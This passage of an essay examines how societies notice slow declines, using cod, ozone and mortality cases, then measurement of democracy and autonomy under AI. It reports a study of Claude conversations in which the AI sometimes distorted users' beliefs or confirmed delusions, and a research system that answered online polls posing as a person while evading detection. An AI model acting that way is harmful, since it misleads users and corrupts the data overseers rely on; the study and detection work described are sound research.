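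The fishermen's observations also reached the scientists in the wrong form. Scientists cannot put a complaint at a harbour meeting into a model the way they can a logbook of catches per trap. Hutchings and Fischer, presenting interviews with inshore fishers a few years after the closure, describe the fishers' knowledge as very different from the kind that assessments generally use. They suggest that gathering it systematically could help.

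By late 1988, the department's scientists had learned from new methods and two more years of data that boats had been taking at least twice the planned share of cod since 1977. An independent panel confirmed that the stock was in decline and called for an immediate cut in fishing, which was then removing about a third of the fishable cod each year (Harris, 1990, *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*). The panel judged that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and might have treated the fishermen's growing scepticism as a warning if they had been less committed to the belief that the plan was working. Even so, it saw no "immediate threat" to the stock's survival. Later that year, another task force considered how to carry out the recommendations (Emery, 1992, *The Northern Cod Crisis*). The government closed the fishery in July 1992, more than two years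 after the panel had reported.

So the scientists took about eleven years to discover that the boats were overfishing, but only about three to see that the stock had begun to decline after its mid-1980s peak. The government then took almost four more years to decide what to do. Much of that last delay was in acting on the problem rather than in noticing it, since the minister had a clear warning in print by 1990.

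### Ozone readings on sheets of paper

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy this ozone. They expected a small, even loss. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives the forecast as about 1% a decade worldwide, with the first signs at a height of about 40 km. Few people thought to look for a large loss over Antarctica.

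The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley station since 1956. UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* describes how scientists wrote the readings on sheets of paper, leaving a huge backlog to check by the time the physicist Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977. For an open day at the survey's headquarters, he compared the latest readings with those from a decade or more earlier. He expected them to match, which would have reassured visitors about spray cans and Concorde. When they didn't, he kept working through the backlog to find out whether that year was a fluke. The full record showed that spring ozone above the station had been falling since the late 1970s and was down by about a third by 1984.

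*On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues) dates the start of the decline to about 1975. A normal Antarctic spring reading was about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone. By October 1983 Halley's readings were down to about 200, a loss of some 12 units a year. If readings varied by about 25 units from spring to spring, the formula used earlier for a yearly survey suggests that an up-to-date record would have shown this trend after about six years, around 1981. The same station would have needed about seventy years to detect a loss of 1% a decade. So the scientists found the decline mainly because it was much faster than anyone had predicted.

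American satellites had also been measuring the ozone. In IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), Richard McPeters of NASA wrote that the agency's software kept the low readings, denying a popular story that it threw them out as errors and so made NASA miss the discovery. The software flagged any reading below 180 units as doubtful because no reliable measurement had ever been so low. NASA processed the data about nine months late, so the team reached the readings for October 1983 in the middle of 1984, when the number of flags suddenly jumped.

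The team then compared the satellite with an instrument on the ground, as careful scientists should. The only Antarctic readings they had were from the South Pole, where the station reported a normal 300 units. Somebody there had been measuring at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet. Halley's readings would have supported the satellite, but the British did not send them to the international archive. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask about his low values. His letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone passed it on to the team that did. New South Pole readings agreed with the satellite in October 1984, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August.

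*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) came out first, in May. Joseph Farman later remembered NASA's part differently. He said in an interview, which a reader quotes below *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017), that nobody had been looking at the flagged data. The conference summary shows that somebody had looked by the end of 1984, but the evidence for the months before that is mostly the NASA scientists' own word. Gavin blames poor communication between separate groups of researchers. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had presented unusually low readings from another Antarctic station at a conference in 1984, but few people took notice.

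An earlier hint may have come in 1978. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies recalls plotting where the software for an older satellite had failed and seeing the failures cluster over Antarctica. His senior colleagues discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving it. Springtime ozone is naturally low there, so they may not have missed anything, but nobody seems to have taken responsibility for finding out.

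Events moved quickly after May 1985. The NASA team showed a map of the hole in August, and The New York Times printed one in November. Scientists soon agreed that the loss was real but disagreed about its cause. Some thought ozone-poor air was rising from below, and others blamed the solar cycle. On 16 September 1987 a research aircraft flew from Chile into the hole and found that ozone was low where a chlorine compound was high. NOAA, the American atmospheric agency, describes this finding as some of the most compelling evidence against CFCs. Hansen (2012) records that governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs on the same day as the flight. Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988) reported the following summer that the expedition's data "leave no doubt" about the main cause.

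Governments therefore acted before the explanation was secure. It is less clear how much the ozone hole influenced them. Bhartia and McPeters note that plans to phase out CFCs predated its discovery, and they doubt that the discovery directly influenced the signing of the treaty. UKRI cites a 2015 estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the treaty would have come five to ten years later without the discovery. Shanklin's explanation is that politicians could look at a picture of the hole, voters feared cancer, and manufacturers already had substitutes for CFCs. Few of these conditions would hold for a slow loss that nobody can photograph.

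### Sixteen years of death certificates

In November 2015 the Princeton economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton reported that the death rate of white Americans in midlife had been rising since the end of the 1990s. For the twenty years before that, the rate for white Americans aged 45 to 54 had fallen by about 2% a year, as it had in other rich countries. It kept falling in those countries, but among white non-Hispanic Americans it rose by about half a percent a year, from 381.5 deaths per 100,000 in 1999 to 415.4 in 2013. The rise was largest among those with no education beyond high school, at 134 per 100,000. Drug overdoses, suicide and liver disease from alcohol accounted for most of the overall increase. Case and Deaton calculated that about half a million deaths would have been avoided if the earlier decline had continued.

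These figures came from public records and had little noise. In a group with about 100,000 deaths a year, random variation is only about 300 deaths, or 0.3%, while the gap between the old trend and the new one grew by about 2.5% a year. Even allowing for bad winters and the like, a demographer watching this group could probably have seen the break by 2002 or 2003. *Deaths of Despair*, a review of later research, calls the 2015 paper the first to document the reversal.

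Other people had already noticed parts of it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which compiles the death records, described painkiller overdoses as an epidemic in 2011. In 2013 it reported that the suicide rate among Americans aged 35 to 64 had risen by 28% between 1999 and 2010. But nobody had added up the causes for one group and compared the total with that group's past totals. Kasirzadeh's "risk fragmentation" is the same failure on a larger scale. American life expectancy, the most familiar statistic, didn't reveal the problem. It was still rising until 2014 because older people were living longer and midlife death rates were falling among Black and Hispanic Americans.

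Within days of the paper's publication, critics found a flaw in it. Case and Deaton had treated everyone from 45 to 54 as one group, but the large generation born after the Second World War was moving through it, so its members were older on average in 2013 than in 1999. A 54-year-old is about twice as likely to die in a given year as a 45-year-old, so if the group's average age rose by half a year, its death rate would rise by about 4% even if no one's health changed. That would account for about 15 of the extra 34 deaths per 100,000.

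In a letter published in 2016, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach adjusted the death rate for age. They found that it rose until about 2005 and then levelled off, and that the marked increase was among women. Case and Deaton replied that their central finding still held, since death rates that should have fallen had not. Gelman agreed that the contrast with other countries was still striking. Both sides had the same records and could settle most of the dispute in a few months, as supporters of the second position would expect.

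Case and Deaton have had less success in establishing the cause. In their later work, as summarised in *Qualitative evidence for the determinants of deaths of despair*, they blame disadvantages that grew from one generation to the next, including stagnant wages, worse health and the loss of communal identity. The economist Christopher Ruhm puts more weight on the supply of dangerous drugs. A government would start with pharmacies and dealers if it accepted Ruhm's explanation, but with jobs if it accepted theirs.

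### Where the time went

The dates below are approximate, and the delay before detection depends on the starting year. For cod, the delay rises from three years to eleven if we count from the start of overfishing in 1977 instead of the later fall in the stock.

| | Northern cod | Antarctic ozone | White midlife deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline began | 1985 | 1975 | 1999 |
| Somebody detected the trend | 1988 | 1983–84 | 2015 |
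| Years before detection | 3 | 8–9 | 16 |
| Experts agreed on the main cause | Still arguing over details | 1987–88 | Still arguing |
| Wide agreement that it was real and bad | By 1992 | 1985–87 | 2015–16 |

People took longest to notice the deaths, even though nearly every death in the United States produces a certificate. The cod scientists, by contrast, had to estimate a population spread over a vast area of sea from two unreliable proxies. This suggests that missing data was not the main obstacle. The obvious difference is that the department had to assess the cod every year, so somebody had to explain each new figure to a minister, whereas no official had to explain the death rate of white people in their late forties.

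The ozone case had elements of both. Halley's readings existed, but they were as useless as the pollen in Rapa Nui's swamps until Shanklin reached them in his backlog. The satellite team did examine its data, but a false reading from the South Pole delayed it for a few months. Better data would have helped, and so would a rule that every station send its readings to the same archive.

Only the cod scientists were misled by a proxy for years, partly because trawler crews could keep up their catches by finding the remaining dense shoals. When technology helps people score well on a measure, the measure can stop tracking what they care about, and Christiano fears that this will happen on a larger scale with AI. The cod scientists corrected their error when they collected more data and changed their methods. Empty nets would also have revealed the decline eventually, but a town council worried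 about its independence would have no such check.

Disagreement over the causes of a decline did little to delay people in noticing it. They accepted that ozone was being lost, and that death rates among white Americans in midlife were not falling as they should have been, well before they agreed on why. Such disagreement may do more to delay a remedy, although governments signed the Montreal Protocol before chemists had finished working out the cause of ozone loss.

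The three cases only partly support the second position. Records let people discover declines that no individual could have seen, and once somebody published a clear finding, other experts confirmed or corrected it within a year or two. But for most of the delay, the records went unread or the people reading them trusted a bad proxy. A society that wants to notice AI-driven drift will need to make someone responsible for reading the figures each year, and give that person a reason to compare them with figures from decades ago. Three cases are too few to say how often this would be enough.

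### The declines that nobody found

The cases on a historian's list are also a biased selection. A decline that a society measured but never noticed cannot be on the list, because somebody would have to notice it to put it there. The list would look the same whether societies noticed one in ten of the declines they measured or nine in ten.

The delays on such a list probably also understate how long societies take to notice a decline, because a list made today omits any decline that began in 2000 but won't be noticed until 2050. These three cases are famous because they ended in a closed fishery, a treaty and a national argument. Smaller losses may have passed without any such event.

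Death records suggest that measuring a decline isn't enough to make a society notice it. According to *The U.S. Health Care System on the Eve of the Covid-19 Epidemic*, midlife death rates among Native Americans rose by 34% after 2000, and by the late 2010s they were 59% higher than those of white Americans. The rise that Case and Deaton reported among white Americans was about 9%, over a slightly different period and age range. The steeper rise was recorded on the same kind of death certificate but attracted much less attention. *US exceptionalism?* (Dowd, Doniec and colleagues, 2024) said that trends in midlife deaths were less well understood outside the United States, even though many of the countries it examined have excellent records.

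Researchers could get a much better estimate of how often measured declines are noticed by starting from the records instead of the famous cases. They could draw a random sample of official series at least thirty years old, on subjects such as school attendance, river flow and court waiting times. Using only the numbers, they would identify every lasting decline, then search newspapers, journals and parliamentary debates for the first person who pointed it out. With about a hundred declines, they could estimate the share noticed within ten years, give or take about 10 percentage points. They would have to define a decline in advance, or they would be tempted to include the ones they had already heard of.

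This would still miss declines that the researchers themselves failed to spot. To estimate how many, two teams could search the same archive separately and compare their results, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. If one team found 40 declines, the other found 30, and 12 were on both lists, the archive would contain about 100 declines (40 × 30 / 12), including about 42 that neither team found. The method assumes that the teams search independently. If some declines are hard for anybody to see, both teams will tend to miss the same ones, and the true number will be higher than the estimate.

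A statistics office could also test its own staff by adding artificial declines to copies of its data series, then recording how many the staff report and how many years of data they need before they report each one. This would measure how well staff detect declines, but it wouldn't show whether the public would care.

To find out whether measuring a decline leads people to notice it, researchers would need to compare measured declines with unmeasured ones. Groundwater might provide examples. Suppose that water tables were falling at about the same rate in two neighbouring regions, and that one began publishing the depth of its wells in 1970 and the other in 1995. If farmers and officials in the first region were discussing the problem by 1980, but those in the second did not mention it until the late 1990s, the published figures probably made the difference. If both regions began to complain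 in the same year, when the shallow wells ran dry, people probably noticed because of the dry wells rather than the figures.

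## Can autonomy and the quality of institutions be measured?

Farmers can measure a falling water table by lowering a tape into a well, but researchers usually have to rely on people's judgement to measure democracy or autonomy. The people judging may have got used to the decline themselves, so those who think AI could erode things too abstract to count expect such measurements to fail. Several groups of researchers have tried anyway, using expert opinion, chatbot conversations and hospital records.

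### How V-Dem scores a democracy

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, collects ratings of 202 countries and territories from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. It mostly asks them narrow questions, such as whether a particular national election was free and fair, rather than how democratic a country is. They choose from a short list of answers. On the election question, 0 means that the official result had little to do with what voters wanted, and 4 means that any errors were largely unintentional and had no significant consequences.

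A statistical model then combines the answers. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that the model allows for experts who are habitually strict or lenient, and gives less weight to those whose ratings move in the opposite direction from other experts'. V-Dem merges related answers into scores from 0 to 1 for clean elections, freedom of expression and freedom of association. Two further scores, for the share of citizens who can vote and for whether officials are elected, need no expert opinion. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index is the midpoint between the product of the five scores and their average.

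Suppose a country scores a perfect 1 on all five components until its government takes over the press and its score for freedom of expression falls to 0.5. The product of the five scores is then 0.5, and their average, if all five count equally, is 0.9. The index is halfway between the two, so it falls from 1 to 0.7. V-Dem multiplies as well as averages because it thinks good elections cannot fully make up for a government-controlled press. Anyone who disagrees could average the same ratings and report a fall to only 0.9.

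The project's headline findings use a second index, the Liberal Democracy Index, which adds civil liberties, the rule of law, and the checks that courts and legislatures place on a government. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 that were becoming more democratic, down from 27. The size of the global decline depends on how much weight each country is given.

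| Weight given to each country | Peak score | Fall since the peak | When the score was last this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.41 (2012) | 10% | 1995 |
| By population | 0.39 (2003) | 30% | 1978 |
| By size of economy | 0.60 (2000) | 36% | More than 50 years ago |

The population-weighted figure describes the average person, while the equally weighted figure describes the average country, so Timor-Leste counts as much as India. Both are valid, but a journalist who writes that democracy is back to 1978 levels is using the more alarming of the two.

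The United States accounts for much of the latest fall. V-Dem no longer classes it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over fifty years. The country's score for the legislature's checks on the president fell by a third in 2025, while its scores for elections held steady.

### Elections that governments still lose

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng tested whether democracy was really declining worldwide, using evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. They reasoned that if leaders around the world were entrenching themselves, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. But ruling parties have lost at about the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of the vote have, if anything, shrunk. Constitutional limits on leaders have stayed the same or grown slightly, and leaders haven't become more likely to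 evade term limits. Governments have jailed more journalists since the early 2000s, but fewer journalists have been killed for doing their job.

Little and Meng suspect that V-Dem's experts have become gloomier. Newspapers now write far more about democratic decline, and often illustrate it with extreme cases such as Hungary and Russia. Mood could easily affect the ratings, because the five to ten experts who usually rate each item typically differ from the average by almost a full point on a scale from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. V-Dem's model corrects for an expert who is always strict, but it assumes that nobody's standards change over time.

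Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help to run V-Dem, call this supposed gloom "bad-vibes bias" and say their tests found no evidence of it. They argue that the person rating Ghana's courts is an expert on them and should know whether the country is an exception to a worldwide trend. They add that would-be autocrats now rarely stuff ballot boxes and instead put pressure on judges, broadcasters and campaign groups, which no simple count captures. But they concede that if all of a country's experts became stricter at the same time, the model probably could not correct for it.

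With every country weighted equally, the index has fallen by about 0.04 in thirteen years, or 0.003 a year. If the experts had become slightly stricter each year, enough to lower the average rating by that amount, this would account for the whole decline. Adding more experts would not fix the problem, because an error that they all share does not average out.

The experts' standards could also loosen, which is a more serious problem for detecting AI-driven drift. If experts slowly got used to ministers who approve whatever an AI system drafts, they would rate each year a little too generously, and a real decline of 0.003 a year would not show up in the index. V-Dem has already had a similar problem with the experts who rate 1789 to 1920, who tend to be less strict than those who rate recent decades, probably because they compare each government with others of its time. V-Dem adjusts for the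 difference, and since 2020 it has asked newly recruited experts to rate selected years back to 1900 so that they have a longer period in mind.

Other political scientists have taken both sides. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* supports Little and Meng, arguing that disappointed observers mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a decline. On this account, the observers' baseline was faulty in an unusual way, because they compared the present with the progress they had expected. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to settle the matter by predicting the experts' scores from easily observed facts alone. They still found some decline, but it started later and was smaller than in some of the original indices.

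Little and Meng agree with V-Dem that democracy has declined in Hungary and Venezuela, and their data end in 2021, so they offer no evidence against V-Dem's findings for the United States in 2025. They disagree with V-Dem about a slow change in a worldwide average, which is closer to what AI-driven drift would look like. Knutsen and colleagues themselves say it is hard to see any global trend in changes over one year, but 32 countries clearly declined on the electoral index over the ten years to 2022, and only 11 clearly improved.

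So experts can measure a large decline in one country's institutions well enough to convince their critics. But thousands of experts and decades of ratings have not produced agreement about a small decline spread across the world, partly because the two sides mean different things by democracy. Among the more democratic countries, the correlation between V-Dem's electoral index and an index that Knutsen and colleagues attribute to Little and Meng is only 0.16.

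V-Dem's electoral index also has a gap that matters for AI. V-Dem's definition of an electoral democracy requires that elected officials actually hold power, but the relevant part of the index records only whether and how officials are elected. A country could get the top score on that part even if its ministers signed laws they had not read. V-Dem could add a question about who really makes decisions and ask experts to answer it for past years as well. This would create a baseline retrospectively, which nobody could have done for the ozone layer, though it would depend on the experts' memory and reading of history.

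### What people let a chatbot decide

Researchers who study autonomy disagree even more about what they are trying to measure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a survey of 272 experts, uses a definition of lost autonomy that covers people who hand key decisions to AI, people who feel disempowered and people whose minds have weakened. Someone could hand key decisions to AI without feeling disempowered. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and complain that writers on AI often warn about losing control without defining it. A town council with an AI adviser might achieve more of its goals than before while setting fewer of them itself, so a survey would need separate questions about setting goals and achieving them.

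In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define disempowerment in a way that they could apply to a conversation. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into putting the economy first, or draft a public comment for her that does not express what she thinks.

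The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They could seldom tell from a transcript what somebody truly values, so they mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. They used Claude models to rate this potential from none to severe. They counted a conversation as severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion or the user handed over decisions across many parts of life.

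Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort a user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of conversations about software. Users showed signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back and said "it wasn't me".

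These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The study also didn't compare the chatbots' advice with human advice. Friends also tell each other to leave "toxic" boyfriends, and nobody recorded how often they did so before chatbots existed.

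Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. They had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps unrated ones for only a limited time. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. This was partly because people talked more about risky subjects such as relationships, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers don't know why. As Claude improved, users may have sent fewer complaints about simple mistakes, so that troubling conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude.

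Most worryingly, users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations that might disempower them, and to those with signs that they had come to believe something false. They did so far less often when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often because they already regretted it. People therefore seem to notice when an AI system has led them to send the wrong message, but not when it has led them to believe something false. If a government tracked autonomy by asking people whether they were satisfied with their AI assistants, its figures could improve as the problem grew.

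Two of the four authors are from Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so they have interests on both sides. A bigger limitation is that they studied each conversation separately. They could not see whether a person made fewer decisions for herself over two years, which is the kind of change creeping normality would hide.

To detect that, researchers would need to decide which of a person's values to use as the standard. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel (2026)* proposes a formal answer, which uses the values she had before she began taking the AI's advice:

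*Disempowerment* = *V*(alone) − *V*(now)

Here *V*(alone) is how well she could have done without the adviser, and *V*(now) is how well she can expect to do with it. Both scores use her original values. Suppose she could have reached 60 points alone and now expects 45. Her loss is 15 points, even if she would score her present life at 80 by the values she holds today.

This removes the shifting baseline by definition, but it also counts ordinary changes in what a person cares about as losses. A man who cared mostly about parties at twenty and about his children at forty would appear to have lost a great deal. The paper leaves for future work the case in which an adviser changes what a person wants, which is the hardest difficulty the town council raised.

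### Doctors without their AI system

Skills are easier to measure than values. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, small growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals record how often each doctor finds at least one. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues used these records in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, but the doctors still did some examinations without it.

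In the three months before the AI system arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The 6-point difference is about 2.6 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. It suggests that doctors who get used to AI assistance become worse at working without it.

Other changes could also explain the drop. The centres carried out 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Even with the AI system, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Heavier workloads or healthier patients would lower the later detection rates both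 with and without AI. A loss of skill could do the same if doctors had stopped looking closely and relied on the system to catch what they missed.

Studies of other professions have similar findings, although many are small or rely on self-reports. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites research in which auditors who had worked mainly with decision-support software did worse on audit tasks than others with similar experience. It also describes an experiment in which students reviewed one another's work with help from an AI tool, then wrote shorter and more generic comments when the researchers took the tool away. But the experiment did not follow the students long term, so they may never have learned the skill rather than lost it.

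People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. Buijsman and colleagues agree that a programmer who writes better code with AI may have given up nothing that matters. They worry more about people who are supposed to check an AI system's decisions, because such systems rarely show signs of failing. A doctor who can't find adenomas without AI will have trouble telling when the system has missed one.

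The colonoscopy study at least shows that researchers can detect this kind of loss quickly. They had a clear test, records from before AI and a group of patients the doctors examined without it. Few other jobs have all three. Hospitals have no similar record of whether doctors still decide for themselves which treatment a dying patient would want.

### A moral decline that the surveys do not show

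Researchers could also ask people directly whether they have less control over their lives than they used to, but *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), by Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, gives a strong reason to be cautious about the answers. They collected 177 questions from American surveys between 1949 and 2019 that asked whether people were becoming less honest, kind or good. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said that morality was declining. They then looked at 107 questions that had asked people over several decades about the morality of their own time. If morality had been falling for seventy years, those answers should have got steadily worse, but they hardly changed.

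A shifting baseline produces the opposite mistake. If honesty scored 80 a generation ago and scores 60 now, people who believe it was always 60 will miss the decline. If it has been 60 all along, people who remember it as 80 will report a decline that never happened. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest people imagine a better past because they hear mostly bad news about strangers today and their bad memories fade faster than their good ones.

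Either mistake could explain why retired and younger officials disagree about how well their ministry used to treat the public. Researchers could settle such a dispute in 2040 only if someone records in the 2020s what members of the public say about the ministry.

Even answers from the time have a weakness, including those in Mastroianni and Gilbert's evidence. If people judge their neighbours by the standards of the day, similar answers every decade could mean either that morality hasn't changed or that standards have fallen along with behaviour. Some of the questions were about events, such as whether the respondent had been assaulted or mugged in the past year, and standards have less effect on those answers. A survey about autonomy should also use questions about events, such as "Did a person explain the decision to you?" rather than "Do you feel in control?"

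### Measuring AI's share

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several figures that governments could track to see whether people are losing influence. Besides labour's share of GDP, which is already measured, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the proportion of popular content that people create. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still understand their laws.

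| Indicator | Does it exist? | Baseline from before AI | How it could look healthy while people lose influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | Yes | About a century | Companies pay people to approve what AI systems decide |
| AI's share of GDP | No agreed method | Close to zero | Accountants count only what companies spend on AI |
| Major decisions made mainly by AI | Scattered records at best | Close to zero | A manager signs every recommendation |
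| Popular content made by people | Estimates only | Close to 100% | Writers put their names on AI-written work |
| Complexity of laws | Anyone can calculate it from the statute book | Centuries | AI systems draft short, clear laws that nobody debates |

Labour's share of GDP is the best of these measures for the economic version of the story. It has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, so economists would notice if it fell to 30%. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fall towards zero in their main economic scenario. AI-driven drift would therefore probably be visible in the economy, at least for the first two stages of noticing. The loss would be much harder to see if companies kept people on the payroll but stopped relying on their judgement.

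Figures for AI's own activity are unusual in that they need no early measurements as a baseline. AI's share of GDP in 1990, for example, was close to zero. But measuring that share now requires deciding what to count. Suppose a bank earns $100 million a year from loans that an AI system approves. It pays $2 million for the system and would have to pay loan officers $20 million to do the same work. AI's contribution could be $2 million or $20 million, or possibly more if the system chooses borrowers better than any loan officer could.

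The fraction of decisions made by AI has a similar problem. If a director signs each major decision, a company could report that people make all of them. As with the council's amendments, the fact that she rarely overrules the AI would not show whether she is careless or the AI is very good. Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell helpful assistance from a loss of human influence.

### Planted errors and rubber stamps

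A bank could learn more about its director by deliberately giving her some bad recommendations. Suppose auditors add 200 faulty loan approvals a year to the bank's queue and cancel any that get through. If she and her colleagues catch 80% of them one year and 60% the next, the fall is more than four times its standard error. The bank would have clear evidence of a decline after only two years, because the auditors know the right answer in each case. The test would show whether people still check the system's work, but not whether they still choose the bank's aims.

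V-Dem could test its experts in a similar way by asking them to rate the same description of an imaginary country every year. If the ratings fell, the experts must have become stricter, and V-Dem could subtract that change from its index. Rising ratings would mean the experts were getting used to bad government. V-Dem would need several such descriptions and some new experts each year, since people might remember their earlier answers.

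Researchers could also test the proposed indicators on institutions that are now widely agreed to have lost their power. The Roman Senate went on meeting and voting for centuries after the emperors had taken control. Counting its meetings would not have revealed this loss, but counting how often senators rejected an emperor's proposal might have. Historians could collect records from a few dozen such bodies and a similar number that kept their power, then hide the names and dates. If people scoring the records could tell the two groups apart from the early years alone, we would have good reason to think that the indicators could detect a similar loss of power to AI. If they also needed the later years, the indicators might still detect the loss, but too late to help.

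Autonomy would need a different test. Researchers could recruit several thousand people who rarely use AI and give a random half of them a personal AI assistant for two years. At the start, everyone would write down what they wanted from their work, friendships and money. At the end, other people could judge how closely each participant's decisions matched that statement, without knowing who had an assistant. If those with an assistant had moved further from their original aims, they might have been manipulated or might have learned something. The researchers could then take the assistants away for six months and ask the participants which of their decisions they would still make.

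## Would AI weaken the surveys, statistics and news that should report the change?

Most tests of autonomy depend on real people answering questions and on somebody publishing the results. An islander who felled a palm could see the rest of the forest as well as before, but AI could change institutions and also damage the surveys, statistics and news reports that people would use to detect the change. Christiano expects AI to undermine people's ability to perceive what has gone wrong. Some of these sources, however, were in trouble before AI could have contributed much.

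### Households that stopped answering

Britain's unemployment rate comes from the Labour Force Survey, which interviews a random sample of households. Nearly half of the selected households took part in 2013, but only about 17% did in the summer of 2023. That October the Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's main estimates, and when it resumed them in February 2024, it labelled them as still in development. It has since sent interviewers back to people's doors. As of 2025, it planned to switch to a replacement survey in late 2026 or 2027. The response rate for the equivalent American survey fell from about 90% in the early 2010s to under 70% in 2025.

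Low response distorts a survey figure only if people who refuse differ from people who answer. Suppose a survey asks whether an official explained a decision, and the share saying yes is 5 percentage points higher among people who answer than it would have been among those who refuse. At 90% response, the published figure is half a point too high. At 17%, it is about 4 points too high. A fall in response from 90% to 17% could therefore hide a decline of more than 3 points in the true share. Statisticians give extra weight to groups that respond less, but this corrects only for traits they know about, such as age and region.

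The American figures have also come under political pressure. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak hiring and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Hours later President Trump dismissed its head, Erika McEntarfer, claiming without evidence that she had rigged the numbers. His first choice to replace her, E. J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, and Trump withdrew the nomination that September. The dismissal changed no published figure, but it gave future heads of the bureau a reason to fear reporting bad news.

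Then the federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November. The bureau interviewed no households about October, so the United States has no unemployment rate for that month, the first gap since the series began in 1948. One missing month hardly matters for detecting a fifteen-year trend, but a long decline in response rates is more dangerous because it can create a false trend or cancel out a real one.

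### Surveys that people leave to a chatbot

A newer problem for online polls is that AI can answer them while posing as a person. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI system that could fill in online surveys by itself. According to *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), an article from his university, Dartmouth, the system gave coherent answers, kept up a consistent persona and evaded nearly all existing detection methods. Westwood calculated that adding 10 to 52 fake responses would have reversed the predicted result in seven major national polls before the 2024 election.

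A few fake responses were enough to change which candidate led because the race was close. If 1,500 people split 50.5% to 49.5%, the leader is ahead by 15 people, so adding 16 fake responses for the other candidate reverses the order. But those 16 responses move each candidate's share by only about half a point, which is too little to hide a large change in public opinion.

To estimate how many AI agents were already answering online surveys, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried twelve detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people they had watched take the survey in person. They kept the five tests that caught many agents and few humans, then ran the survey on seven online platforms. Depending on the platform, between 6% and 41% of respondents failed at least one test, compared with 2.4% of the people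 tested in person. The highest rate was on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. The lowest was on Prolific, and was not significantly different from the in-person rate.

Some of those who failed were probably people who broke the rules, for example by pasting in text from elsewhere. Even so, the suspect responses changed the results. Mechanical Turk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people tested in person did, averaging 2.33 against 0.86. Without the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average dropped to 1.22 and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

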